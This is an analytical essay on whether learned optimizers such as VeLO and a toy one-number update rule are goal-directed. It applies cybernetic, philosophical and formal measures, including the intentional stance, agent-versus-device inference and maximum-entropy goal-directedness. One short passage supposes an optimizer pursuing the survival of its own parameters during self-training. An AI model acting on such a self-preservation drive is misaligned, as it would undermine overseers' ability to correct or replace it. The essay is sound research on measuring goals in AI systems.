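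A defender of goals can accept all this and reply that "lower whatever loss is supplied" is still a goal. Many human goals do depend on the situation in this way. Taxi drivers, for example, aim to take passengers where they want to go, and each passenger supplies the destination. But these drivers know the destination. A gradient is much more like being told "left" or "right" at each junction, and a driver can follow such directions without knowing where the trip leads.

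One way to test the reply is to give the optimizer numbers that are not the gradient of any loss. Suppose plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 controls two parameters, x and y, and receives −y as the gradient for x and x as the gradient for y. No loss has these gradients, because it would have to rise all the way around a circle centered on the origin and still return to its starting value. Starting from (1, 0), gradient descent circles the origin once in about 63 steps and ends about 37% farther from it.

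The rule calculates every step exactly as it would on a real task, even though there is no loss to lower. "Subtract a tenth of the supplied numbers" describes its behaviour in both cases, while "lower whatever loss is supplied" describes it only on the real task. The optimizers analysed in 2020 are more complicated, but each copy receives the numbers for only one parameter, so it cannot detect whether the numbers for all the parameters together form the gradient of any function. For rules like these, saying that the goal is to lower whatever loss is supplied seems to add little to a description of how they respond to their inputs.

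The view that a learned optimizer pursues an objective is easier to defend for VeLO, because VeLO receives the loss as well as gradients. Metz and colleagues fed it the validation loss instead of the training loss, while still computing the gradients from the training loss. When the network began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting was milder. This surprised the team, because VeLO's meta-training had never involved validation loss.

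The result fits the objective "lower whatever loss is supplied", with validation loss as the supplied loss. It fits the rule "take smaller steps when the loss signal gets worse" equally well, and VeLO did continue to follow the training gradient. A more demanding test would reverse the gradients while keeping the loss signal accurate. An optimizer that only follows gradients would keep increasing the loss, whereas one that pursued a low loss would stop or reverse direction. VeLO could in principle stop or reverse, because its LSTM can change the network that converts gradients into updates. Gradient-following would be a poor explanation if it did, but a failure would be less informative because VeLO's meta-training did not include tasks with reversed gradients.

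### Candidates that behaviour cannot separate

The last two candidates are hard to tell apart by behaviour, even setting aside the wider dispute over whether behaviour can ever settle what a system's goal is. During a run, an update rule affects only the network it is training, so it cannot improve its score on any other task. Given the same information, a rule that pursued good scores across all of meta-training would therefore make the same updates as one that pursued a good score only on the present task.

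The one-number rule is not an exception, although its value is a compromise that sacrifices a little performance on the steep task for the shallow one. Meta-training made that tradeoff when it added up the two losses. The finished rule has no information about which task it is on, so watching it cannot reveal a preference about the tradeoff.

It is even harder to tell whether a rule pursues its own survival. In ordinary meta-training, a rule influences what happens to its parameters only through its score, so pursuing survival and pursuing a good score would look the same. With Evolution Strategies, even the better of two trial versions does not survive, because the process moves the central parameters some way towards it and then discards both.

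If a learned optimizer were training itself, pursuing the objective it was selected for could require different updates from pursuing the survival of its current parameters. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, 2021) describes a population of learned optimizers that trains itself from random starting parameters, guided by a form of population-based selection. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimizers got better at improving themselves. An optimizer that pursued survival could have protected its current parameters by making no changes, at least until selection replaced it. But learned optimizers normally receive no signal identifying which parameters are their own, and without one, an optimizer that pursued survival would have no reason to treat those parameters differently.

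## Does it correct for disturbances as a goal-directed system does?

Reversing or replacing a learned optimizer's gradients gives it false inputs. An older test for a goal keeps the inputs accurate and disturbs what the system controls. If the system corrects for the disturbance and still reaches the same result, that is some evidence that the result is its goal.

### Purpose as negative feedback

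Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the modern version of this idea to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose built into its operation. A gun does not, because someone can fire it at random. Neither does a clock, because although its designer had a purpose, its movement does not head for any particular end state. The torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls its behaviour and signals from the target hold back movements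 that would otherwise go too far.

The one-number rule uses negative feedback too. On the task with h = 1, the gradient equals x, which is the distance from the minimum, and each step subtracts about 26% of it. Suppose the rule runs for many steps instead of one, starting from x = 1. After five steps, x is 0.22. If someone then overwrites x with 3, the next values are 2.22, 1.64 and 1.21, and ten steps after the change x is down to 0.14. The code corrects for the change without keeping a record of it or of the earlier value of x.

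Feedback can also increase the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal, and overshoots further in the other direction. They compare it to patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth. The one-number rule does the same on a task with h = 8, where each step multiplies x by −1.09, so that 3 becomes −3.28 and then 3.58. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that the machine's feedback has become positive, so it is unclear whether their own definition still covers it, although it is natural to say that the machine has a purpose and fails to achieve it.

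"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" separates simple feedback from prediction. An amoeba follows a moving source, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. If the minimum moves by 0.1 at every step, the one-number rule with h = 1 ends up trailing it by 0.38. Adding hand-written momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the gap to 0.04, because old gradients keep x moving. Momentum contains no estimate of where the minimum is going, so close tracking is weak evidence of prediction.

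### A clock in place of a correction

A second version of the one-number rule could include a clock that sets the step size to zero after step 10. In an undisturbed ten-step run, both versions behave identically and leave x at 0.05, so meta-training on such runs would not favor either one.

If someone moves x to 3 after step 5, the clocked rule brings it back to 0.66 by step 10 and leaves it there. If the move comes at step 12 instead, x stays at 3, with a loss of 4.5.

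A schedule can therefore help achieve a goal without responding to progress towards it. For example, the internal timers in some learned optimizers help to lower the loss by shrinking the steps late in a run, but no error triggers the shrinking. VeLO, whose loss tends to drift upwards after the planned end of a run, may also respond very differently to the same disturbance at different times.

Rosenblueth and colleagues allow that behaviour can be purposeful without feedback during the action. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for anything it sees after starting to alter the movement, but it looks at that particular frog before it strikes. A timer that ignores gradients, by contrast, uses no information from the current task. If it suits the task, this is because earlier tasks in meta-training were similar.

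### Many routes to one end

Philosophers developed the cybernetic idea into what Ernest Nagel called the system-property theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses two properties to summarise the versions by Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon hunting over a field is both, since it can start from anywhere in the field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

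How quickly a system corrects for a disturbance can depend on the size of the disturbance. The loss 1 − exp(−x²/2) has its minimum at zero, like the loss in the one-number example, but is almost flat far from zero. After a push to 3, the one-number rule takmore than 50 steps to bring x back to 1. After a push to 6, it would need over seven million steps to get back to 3.

Lee and McShea (2020) quantify both properties in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Persistence is (G/N − R)/(1 − R), where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would go towards the goal by chance (0.5 on an unbounded number line). A random walk scores about 0, and a system that always moves towards the goal scores 1. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a plot of path length to the goal against starting distance. A system that goes straight to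 the goal scores 1, and detours lower the score.

With zero as the goal, we can work out the scores for the learned value of α and for 0.15, a worse value by the standard of meta-training:

| Task | α = 0.26: persistence | α = 0.26: plasticity | α = 0.15: persistence | α = 0.15: plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h = 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| h = 8 | −1 | never arrives | 1 | 0.67 |

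The value that meta-training rejected does at least as well everywhere, but it is slower. On the task with h = 1, it takes 15 steps to reduce x to a tenth of its starting value, while the learned value takes 8. Meta-training selected for low loss after a single step, so speed counted heavily, but neither measure includes speed.

Lee and McShea applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person using one finger to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria had a persistence of about 0.04 over most of the channel and a plasticity of 0.50 or 0.71, depending on where the goal line was. The person's persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at moderate distances, and their plasticity was 0.18. Multiplying a number by 0.74 scores higher than either on both measures, but it is not more purposeful than a person. Lee and McShea warn against comparing such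 different settings. Whoever uses the measures also has to supply the goal, and Lee and McShea say that the scores cannot show whether something is goal-directed.

The measures also assume that the mechanism stays the same throughout. Over a run of 20 steps, the clocked rule moves towards the goal for ten steps and then stands still for ten. If we count standing still as a move that is not towards the goal, its persistence is 0, the same as a random walk's.

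### What exactly is the system?

A more recent definition, popular in discussions of AI safety, depends only on where a whole system tends to go. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of states into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

By itself, the one-number rule doesn't meet this definition. Its value is 0.26 at both the start and end of an inner run, so it isn't moving towards anything. x converges only when other code stores it, calculates gradients and applies the rule repeatedly. With a real learned optimizer, the system must also include the network, the data and the loss.

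The system recovers from a push to x, but nothing in it restores α if someone changes it. Changing α from 0.26 to −0.26 makes x grow about tenfold in ten steps on the task with h = 1. The system needs the rule to reach its destination, but that destination depends on the loss supplied, so it seems wrong to attribute a goal to the rule alone.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found a related problem with the 1943 definition of behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. On that definition, a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. A finished update rule inside a changing network is almost exactly this case. The 1943 paper partly answers the problem by restricting *active* behaviour to objects that supply the energy for their own output. That rules out the still object, but it doesn't help separate an update rule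 from its surroundings, since one computer powers the rule, the gradient calculation and the network.

On Nagel's theory, the update rule would have a function rather than a goal. According to Tugby, Nagel thought that a part's function depends on the goals of the system it belongs to, as shivering helps to keep the body at 37°C. The update rule's function would then be to help the training system reach low loss. A value of 0.26 that someone typed in on a whim would also have this function, although it has no function on theories that appeal to selection.

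### The marble, the empty mousehole and the salmon

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push in any direction, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Gradient descent in tiny steps closely resembles a marble moving through thick syrup, whose speed is roughly proportional to the slope. As Lee and McShea report, Nagel replied that the marble has no internal parts that respond to one another. Unlike the marble, a training system has such parts, including an update rule that engineers can remove while leaving the network and the gradient calculation intact.

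Nagel's reply therefore excludes the marble and keeps gradient descent, but the definition of an optimizing system has no such requirement. Even the toy timer q, which shrinks by 2% at every step, meets the definition. If someone pushes q to 3, it shrinks back toward zero, though nobody would call reaching zero its goal. *Defining optimization* raises the same worry about very simple dynamical systems, since people usually care about optimization for being unusual or impressive.

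Israel Scheffler objected that people can pursue things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, which cannot send them any signals. A similar problem arises for gradient descent when the loss has no minimum. The loss exp(−x) keeps falling as x grows, and the losses used to train classifiers often have no minimum either. On exp(−x), the one-number rule would increase x forever without approaching any final condition. Even where a minimum exists, the gradient is not really a signal from it. On the flat-sided loss described above, the gradient is 0.03 at x = 3 and 0.61 at x = 1, so the signal is weaker where the error is larger. In these cases, gradient descent is better described as moving downhill than as correcting its distance from a goal.

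Scheffler also asked about a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. Showing that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared is not enough to establish that it is waiting for a mouse, because it would also go after a bowl of cream, and cream is not why it is crouching there. Tugby adds a case in which the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one appeared. The cat would then give up on the mouse, so testing it with a mouse would not reveal its goal.

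An update rule could behave like the cat with the salmon. Suppose we modify the rule so that it stops whenever the gradient exceeds 2. On the task with h = 1, a run from x = 1 never triggers the stop, so the modified rule behaves exactly like the original. A push to 1.9 doesn't trigger the stop either, but after a push to 3 the rule never moves x again, because the push has removed the tendency it was meant to reveal.

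Philosophers have tried to rescue the reply by asking what would happen if the relevant internal properties stayed the same and no obstacles intervened. Tugby doubts that this works, because a list of every possible obstacle would never end, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome makes the claim trivially true. Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a real power of a system that explains what it would do, which allows for goals the system never reaches. But Tugby admits that if the standard for plasticity and persistence is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed. We would then learn very little from classifying a learned optimizer as goal-directed.

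### Does learning make any difference?

These tests cannot show that meta-training gave an update rule a goal, because a rule with 0.26 typed in by hand recovers from every push in the same way as a rule that reached 0.26 through meta-training. System-property theorists would accept this, since they think goal-directedness depends on how a system is organised now. Tugby notes that even a system that arose by accident could be goal-directed.

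Learned optimizers sometimes return to places that plain gradient descent doesn't. The 2020 optimizer that drifted towards (0, 0) on the loss (x − y)²/2 is an example. If someone moved the parameters from (2, 2) to (4, 4), the loss would stay at zero and gradient descent would do nothing, but the learned optimizer would presumably drift back towards the origin. Gradient descent with weight decay, a standard hand-written addition that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, would also drift back. Disturbing a system can therefore help identify what it tends towards, but not whether that tendency had to be learned.

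VeLO receives the trend of the loss, so it might change its step sizes when a push makes the loss rise suddenly, which a fixed learning rate cannot do. Comparing VeLO with well-tuned Adam after identical pushes early and late in a run would show whether meta-training had made recovery faster or more reliable. Even if it had, the two would differ only in degree, and a hand-written rule that reacts to the loss might recover as well as VeLO.

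The tests support a modest kind of goal-directedness, like a thermostat's, for both learned and hand-written rules, as long as it belongs to the whole training system and covers only a limited range of disturbances. Some recent accounts are stricter. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a system to compensate for disturbances, but also to start an action in relation to a goal and end it meaningfully, for example by registering success or giving up. But an engineer starts VeLO's run and fixes its length in advance, so VeLO keeps computing updates until the step count runs out, even if the network reaches its lowest loss halfway through.

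## Is its behaviour best predicted by assuming that it has a goal?

Disturbing a system shows where it tends to go, but that tendency may not be its goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed instead that we can credit a system with a goal if assuming it has one is a good way to predict what it will do next.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting behaviour. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as when someone glances at an alarm clock and expects it to ring at the time shown. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett applies the intentional stance to people, clams, chess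 computers and thermostats, and reports that an electrician found it useful for lightning. He holds that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs.

An observer who knew nothing about VeLO's weights could reason that VeLO wants a low final loss, knows that the run will last 10,000 steps, and will therefore save its small updates for the end. The loss does drop sharply just before the stated end. The same reasoning predicts that VeLO will keep the loss low if the run continues, but the loss tends to drift upwards. The design stance does slightly better. It also predicts the late drop, because meta-training built VeLO to finish runs of a stated length with a low loss, but it makes no prediction about later steps, which VeLO was not built for.

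Comparing the stances matters because predictive success alone is an easy test to pass. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett counts some computers as intentional systems because the intentional stance predicts their behaviour "most efficiently". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Its physiology is unlikely to show what these behaviours have in common, so attributing to it the goal of getting food adds something to the explanation.

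By Bennett's standard, the one-number rule is a poor candidate for having a goal, because "subtract 0.26 times the gradient" already covers everything it does. VeLO is a better candidate, because its behaviour comes from about two million weights that nobody can yet interpret. Assuming that it aims for a low loss explains both its late drop in loss and its smaller steps when a supplied validation loss gets worse, but so does the fact that meta-training selected for low loss.

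### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device description gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a function that the system optimises. Any system can have both, and each description assigns some probability to what the system was observed to do. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

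P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent hypothesis and D is its probability under the device hypothesis. Each is an average over many specific versions, such as different goals. In the most general version, a device description's weight halves with every extra bit of its length, so simple descriptions count for more.

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent hypotheses for a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis assumed that each move depended on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The agent hypothesis assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the results favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, they strongly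 favoured the device hypothesis. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The results favoured the device hypothesis until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, after which they favoured the agent hypothesis by a huge margin.

They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The one-number rule is a similar case. Suppose an observer watches ten steps on the task with h = 1 and notes only that all ten went downhill. Under the device hypothesis, the rule goes downhill with some unknown probability. Under the agent hypothesis, it tries to lower the loss but has some unknown error rate. When we average over all possible values of the unknown probability or error rate, the ten steps have a probability of 1/11 under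 each hypothesis, so the probability that the rule is an agent stays at 1/2.

Suppose the observer also records the size of each step, and the options are to subtract −0.26, 0, 0.26 or 1 times the gradient. On this task the last option takes x straight to zero, so an agent trying to lower the loss should choose it. The rule chooses 0.26 all ten times. Using the formulas from the grid experiment, the probability of this record is 1 in 286 under the device hypothesis and 1 in 649,539 under the agent hypothesis. The record therefore favours the device hypothesis by about 2,270 to 1, although only the observer's notes have changed, not the rule.

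Assuming a goal might work better for a system with a longer mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The network only reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. VeLO, whose LSTM has two million weights, looks like a similar case.

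However, a short description that predicts vaguely needs extra bits to specify each outcome, and these add up. At 32 bits each, VeLO's LSTM weights take up 64 million bits. Suppose VeLO is training a network with 100,000 parameters, and describing it as an agent that seeks a low loss leaves just one bit of uncertainty about each parameter's change. The agent description then needs 100,000 extra bits at every step, so after 640 steps the full list of weights is shorter. VeLO's runs can last hundreds of times longer than that. But someone who only wants to know whether the loss will fall doesn't need to predict 100,000 separate changes, and for that purpose the goal is a much shorter description.

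### Goal-directedness measured in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal hypothesis with pure chance instead of with a device. They call their score maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It starts from a proposed utility function, which gives each outcome a value. It then considers imaginary systems that pursue this utility with every possible degree of competence and are otherwise as random as they can be. The score is the amount by which the best-fitting imaginary system predicts the real one better than a random guess does:

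MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p_β(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions. For each one, d is the option the system took, n is the number of options it had, and p_β(d) is the probability that an imaginary system of competence β would take d in the same situation. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. For a single decision, p_β is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so a system with a β of zero chooses at random and one with a large β almost always chooses the best option.

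Suppose a rule steps downhill 90% of the time and uphill the other 10%, and the utility is 1 for downhill and −1 for uphill. The imaginary system that fits best has β = ln 3 (about 1.10), because it then also goes downhill with probability 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9. Its average log probability, in base 2, is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.47. A random guess between the two options gets −1. The rule's score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

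A rule that always steps downhill scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The score is the same whether meta-training found the rule or a person wrote it, because the formula does not depend on the rule's origin.

A rule that always steps *uphill* also scores 1 bit, since a large negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is accidental, and reliably doing the worst thing isn't accidental either. They mention that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

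The score also depends heavily on how the observer describes the choice. Suppose the options are again the four step sizes, on the task with h = 1 and x starting at 1, and the utility is the negative of the loss after one step. The maximum score is now 2 bits. The one-number rule always chooses 0.26 although a better option is available, so even the best-fitting imaginary system makes that choice with a probability of only 0.27, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess, and the score falls to 0.12 bits.

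If the proposed goal is instead to land on x = 0.74, the rule scores the full 2 bits, because a step of 0.26 leads exactly there. But this goal only restates what the rule does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and advise reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides.

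They also found that achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence of having that goal. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the score of a policy that was optimal for its task fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because more policies would then have done well. Similarly, if almost any sensible update would lower the loss early in training, it is weak evidence of a goal that VeLO's updates do so. Calculating VeLO's score over whole runs would also be very hard, because it would require knowing how systems of every level of competence would choose thousands of successive updates to every parameter.

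### Performance compared with capability

A system may also do badly because it lacks the ability, however much it is directed at the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a system uses the capabilities it has:

score = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

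The rule that goes downhill 90% of the time has an average utility of 0.8, and random choice averages 0. The table assumes that the rule receives accurate gradients and could have gone downhill every time, so its score is 0.8. If noise made the gradients point the right way only 90% of the time, 0.8 would be the best average utility it could achieve, and its score would be 1.

| Rule | Maximum-entropy score | Capability-based score |
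|---|---|---|
| Always downhill | 1 bit | 1 |
| Downhill 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.8 |
| Downhill or uphill at random | 0 bits | 0 |
| Always uphill | 1 bit | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues designed their score for language models, which they asked to build towers out of blocks. They tested the relevant abilities separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements. They then simulated how tall a tower the model could have built if it had fully used those abilities.

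This is difficult to replicate with a learned optimizer, because researchers can't ask it to do one part of its job in isolation. They could compare it with the best possible update rule that has the same architecture and inputs, but meta-training searches for that rule, so a well-trained optimizer would score close to 1 on its training tasks almost by construction. For example, if the one-number rule is considered capable of multiplying the gradient by any constant, then 17/65 gets a perfect score on its two tasks, because no other constant leaves less loss. The score would confirm that meta-training had worked without showing whether the rule pursues low loss.

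### Would it change if its updates had different effects?

None of these scores can distinguish a value that meta-training found from the same value typed in arbitrarily. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) can make this distinction. The paper defines an agent as a system that would choose different actions if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

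Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips on ice to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had the chance to learn about the change would start going left. Kenton and colleagues also require the mouse to stop responding to such changes if its movements no longer affect anything, because it has to adapt because of what its actions bring about.

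The equivalent change for an update rule is to reverse the sign of its updates when the code applies them. The gradients remain accurate, but an update that would have decreased a parameter now increases it. The one-number rule moves x the wrong way, as it does with reversed gradients. On the task with h = 1, x goes from 1 to 2.00 in three steps and keeps growing, and the rule never adapts.

A memory would not help much if the rule still received only gradients. If we turned the loss curve upside down and reflected it from left to right, a normal run on the new curve would supply exactly the same gradients as a reversed run on the old one, but the rule's updates would lower the loss on the new curve. The optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed therefore could not detect that their updates were having the wrong effect in a reversed run.

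Renewed meta-training would change the rule, however. With the sign reversed, the summed loss on the two tasks is (1 + α)²/2 + 2(1 + 4α)², which is lowest at α = −17/65. Starting from 17/65 and taking steps of one hundredth of the slope, as in the earlier example, meta-training would move α to −0.08, −0.20 and −0.24. Renewed meta-training also meets the second condition. If the code discarded every update, the summed loss would be 2.5 for every α, and meta-training would not move α.

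By this test, the agent is the meta-training process together with the rule it produces, not the finished rule alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about ordinary reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally is not. They also apply the test to thermostats. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

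The test distinguishes the learned 0.26 from the arbitrarily chosen number, which is like the rock in the pipe, but it doesn't distinguish learned rules from carefully tuned ones. An engineer choosing a learning rate by trial and error would also have ended up with a negative number.

Kenton and colleagues' test also applies to inner training. If different outputs received a low loss, an update rule would produce a different network, so inner training adapts the network to the effects of its outputs. A learned optimizer can therefore be part of one agent (the process that trains the network) and the product of another (the process that trained the optimizer) without being an agent itself.

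### Could VeLO adapt within a run?

With reversed updates, as with reversed gradients, VeLO could in principle use the trend of the loss to shrink its steps or change direction. Meta-training probably encouraged it to shrink its steps when the loss rises, since large steps are often the cause. It is less clear why meta-training would have encouraged it to change direction, since updates always had their normal effect there.

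Even a complete recovery might not settle whether VeLO passes the test, because the answer depends on what counts as its policy. VeLO's own weights are frozen, so a policy defined by them would be the same as before and would only be receiving different inputs. But the policy could also be the tiny network that VeLO creates for each tensor at every step, and this would have changed. MacDermott and colleagues criticise *Discovering Agents* for this kind of ambiguity. Its method requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, such as a decision rule, and others as ordinary events, but it does not define the difference, so two descriptions of essentially the same system can give opposite answers.

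A simple program could also recover. Suppose we add a line to the one-number rule that flips the sign of its updates whenever the loss has risen three times in a row. When the code reverses its updates, x climbs to 2.00, the sign flips, and x shrinks towards zero. If the updates had no effect, the loss would never rise and the sign would never flip. This program adapts in the way the definition requires, so a recovery by VeLO would be evidence of agency in a sense that one extra line of code can satisfy.

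### A property of the system or of the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model. They direct much of the argument at maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern odd cases, such as a grid with no cheese. A mouse that wanders at random there does as well as any other, so they say that the definition makes it goal-directed towards cheese. This seems unfair, because the measure gives every mouse a score of zero when nothing it does affects the outcome. They acknowledge this but point out that zero is also the highest score available in that case. The zero is more naturally read as an absence of evidence that the mouse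 has a goal.

Their objection about the precision of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or food that it can eat right now, and the measure can't distinguish between these until somebody writes them down as separate goals. The same problem arises with learned optimizers. The one-number rule scored 0.12 bits for lowering the loss and 2 bits for landing on 0.74, and nothing in the formula identifies the second goal as a cheat.

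*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a method that looks inside the system, which might avoid the problem, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since very different weights can serve the same goal. But raw weights are an unpromising place to look. Maheswaranathan and colleagues learned a good deal about their optimizers by studying internal states while the optimizers ran.

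The best reply to the critique accepts that the score depends on a model but denies that this makes it subjective. Speed depends on a frame of reference, yet once the frame is fixed, people can measure speed and be wrong about it. Dennett made a similar claim in "True Believers", where he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see. His *Real Patterns* (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open but which help predict when it will tip over. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, applies the reply to formal measures, arguing that they make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

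The measures limit interpretation. A rule that goes uphill or downhill at random scores zero for any proposed goal. A rule that goes downhill 90% of the time scores at most 0.53 bits on that choice for any goal that depends only on the direction. These limits are facts about the rules, even though a person had to decide to record directions.

But this reply provides no way to separate systems that have goals from those that do not. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, accepts that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways and doubts that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. Millhouse (2021) hopes to recover a firmer realism by asking how short a program could translate a system's physical states into the pattern an interpreter claims to find in them. This would rule out far-fetched interpretations,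 but not the goal of landing on 0.74, which takes very little code to check.

Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures can be useful heuristics if people state the assumptions behind them. For learned optimizers, the measures are probably most useful for comparing specific goals. Whether VeLO has a goal at all may depend on the description someone chooses, but that choice matters less when researchers test whether "low loss at the stated end" predicts its step sizes better than "low loss at every step". They can repeat this test on as many runs as their compute allows.

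## What do its failures on unfamiliar tasks show?

On tasks like those in meta-training, a rule that pursues low loss and one that repeats whatever lowered loss in the past would make nearly the same updates. They are more likely to differ on tasks, network sizes or run lengths unlike any in meta-training. Learned optimizers often fail under those conditions, but what we can infer about their goals depends on how they fail.

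### Inability, another goal or habit

A learned optimizer may fail on an unfamiliar task because it pursues low loss but **lacks the ability** to reach it. It should then keep adjusting its updates using whatever information it has. It may instead be competently pursuing **another goal**, in which case it should reliably reach some different outcome. Or it may have no goal and act from **habit**, repeating responses that worked on its training tasks. Its updates should then follow familiar cues, such as the step count, even while the results get worse.

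The one-number rule fails on a task with h = 10. With α = 17/65, each step multiplies x by −1.62 and the loss by about 2.6, so in a run that starts at x = 1, the loss grows from 5 to about 605 in five steps. Another goal is an unlikely explanation, because the rule doesn't settle on any other outcome. Inability and habit are harder to tell apart. Every step goes in the right direction but overshoots, and the overshoot can't be predicted from a single gradient. A gradient of 10 could come from x = 1 on this task or from x = 10 on the task with h = 1, where a much larger step would be ideal.

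A rule that stored past values of x and the gradient could do better. The first step changes x by −2.62 and the gradient from 10 to −16.2. Dividing the change in the gradient by the change in x gives 10, the value of h, and subtracting a tenth of the new gradient then takes x to zero. If such a rule still subtracted 0.26 times the gradient, its failure would be better explained by habit than by inability. Failures are therefore most informative when the optimizer had useful information and some way to act on it. VeLO receives the trend of the loss and running averages of the gradients, so its failures can be more informative than those of the one-number rule.

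### Where VeLO breaks down

VeLO handles many tasks that were not in its meta-training. Metz and colleagues report that it beat the usual optimizer at training an object detector and matched or beat tuned Adam on models for translation and speech recognition. They use a demanding standard, counting a task as a failure if VeLO does not keep up with a tuned hand-designed optimizer.

One of VeLO's weaknesses is training very large networks. It can adjust to larger networks up to a point, and it took smaller steps on wider Transformers, as engineers do by hand. On one family of Transformers, it reached a lower loss with 10 million parameters than tuned Adam did with 100 million. But on two other kinds of network, Adam caught up with or overtook it as the networks grew, and above about 500 million parameters VeLO generally fell behind. Only a few of its meta-training tasks used networks even 5%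 of that size.

The largest test was a single run on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Training was unstable, and after the same number of steps VeLO did worse than untuned Adafactor, an optimizer related to Adam, even though VeLO's batches were four times as large.

Many language-model runs had already diverged at 100 million parameters. The activations, the values that pass between a network's layers, grew until the computer could no longer represent them accurately. Metz and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on large parameters to the loss, which changed the gradients that VeLO received. VeLO's inputs include the parameter values, so it had information about the growth all along. A habit learned in meta-training would explain why VeLO did not respond, since such growth had probably done little harm in the smaller networks used there. But VeLO may also have been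 less able to respond, because the software for these experiments cut off the signals that it normally shares between layers.

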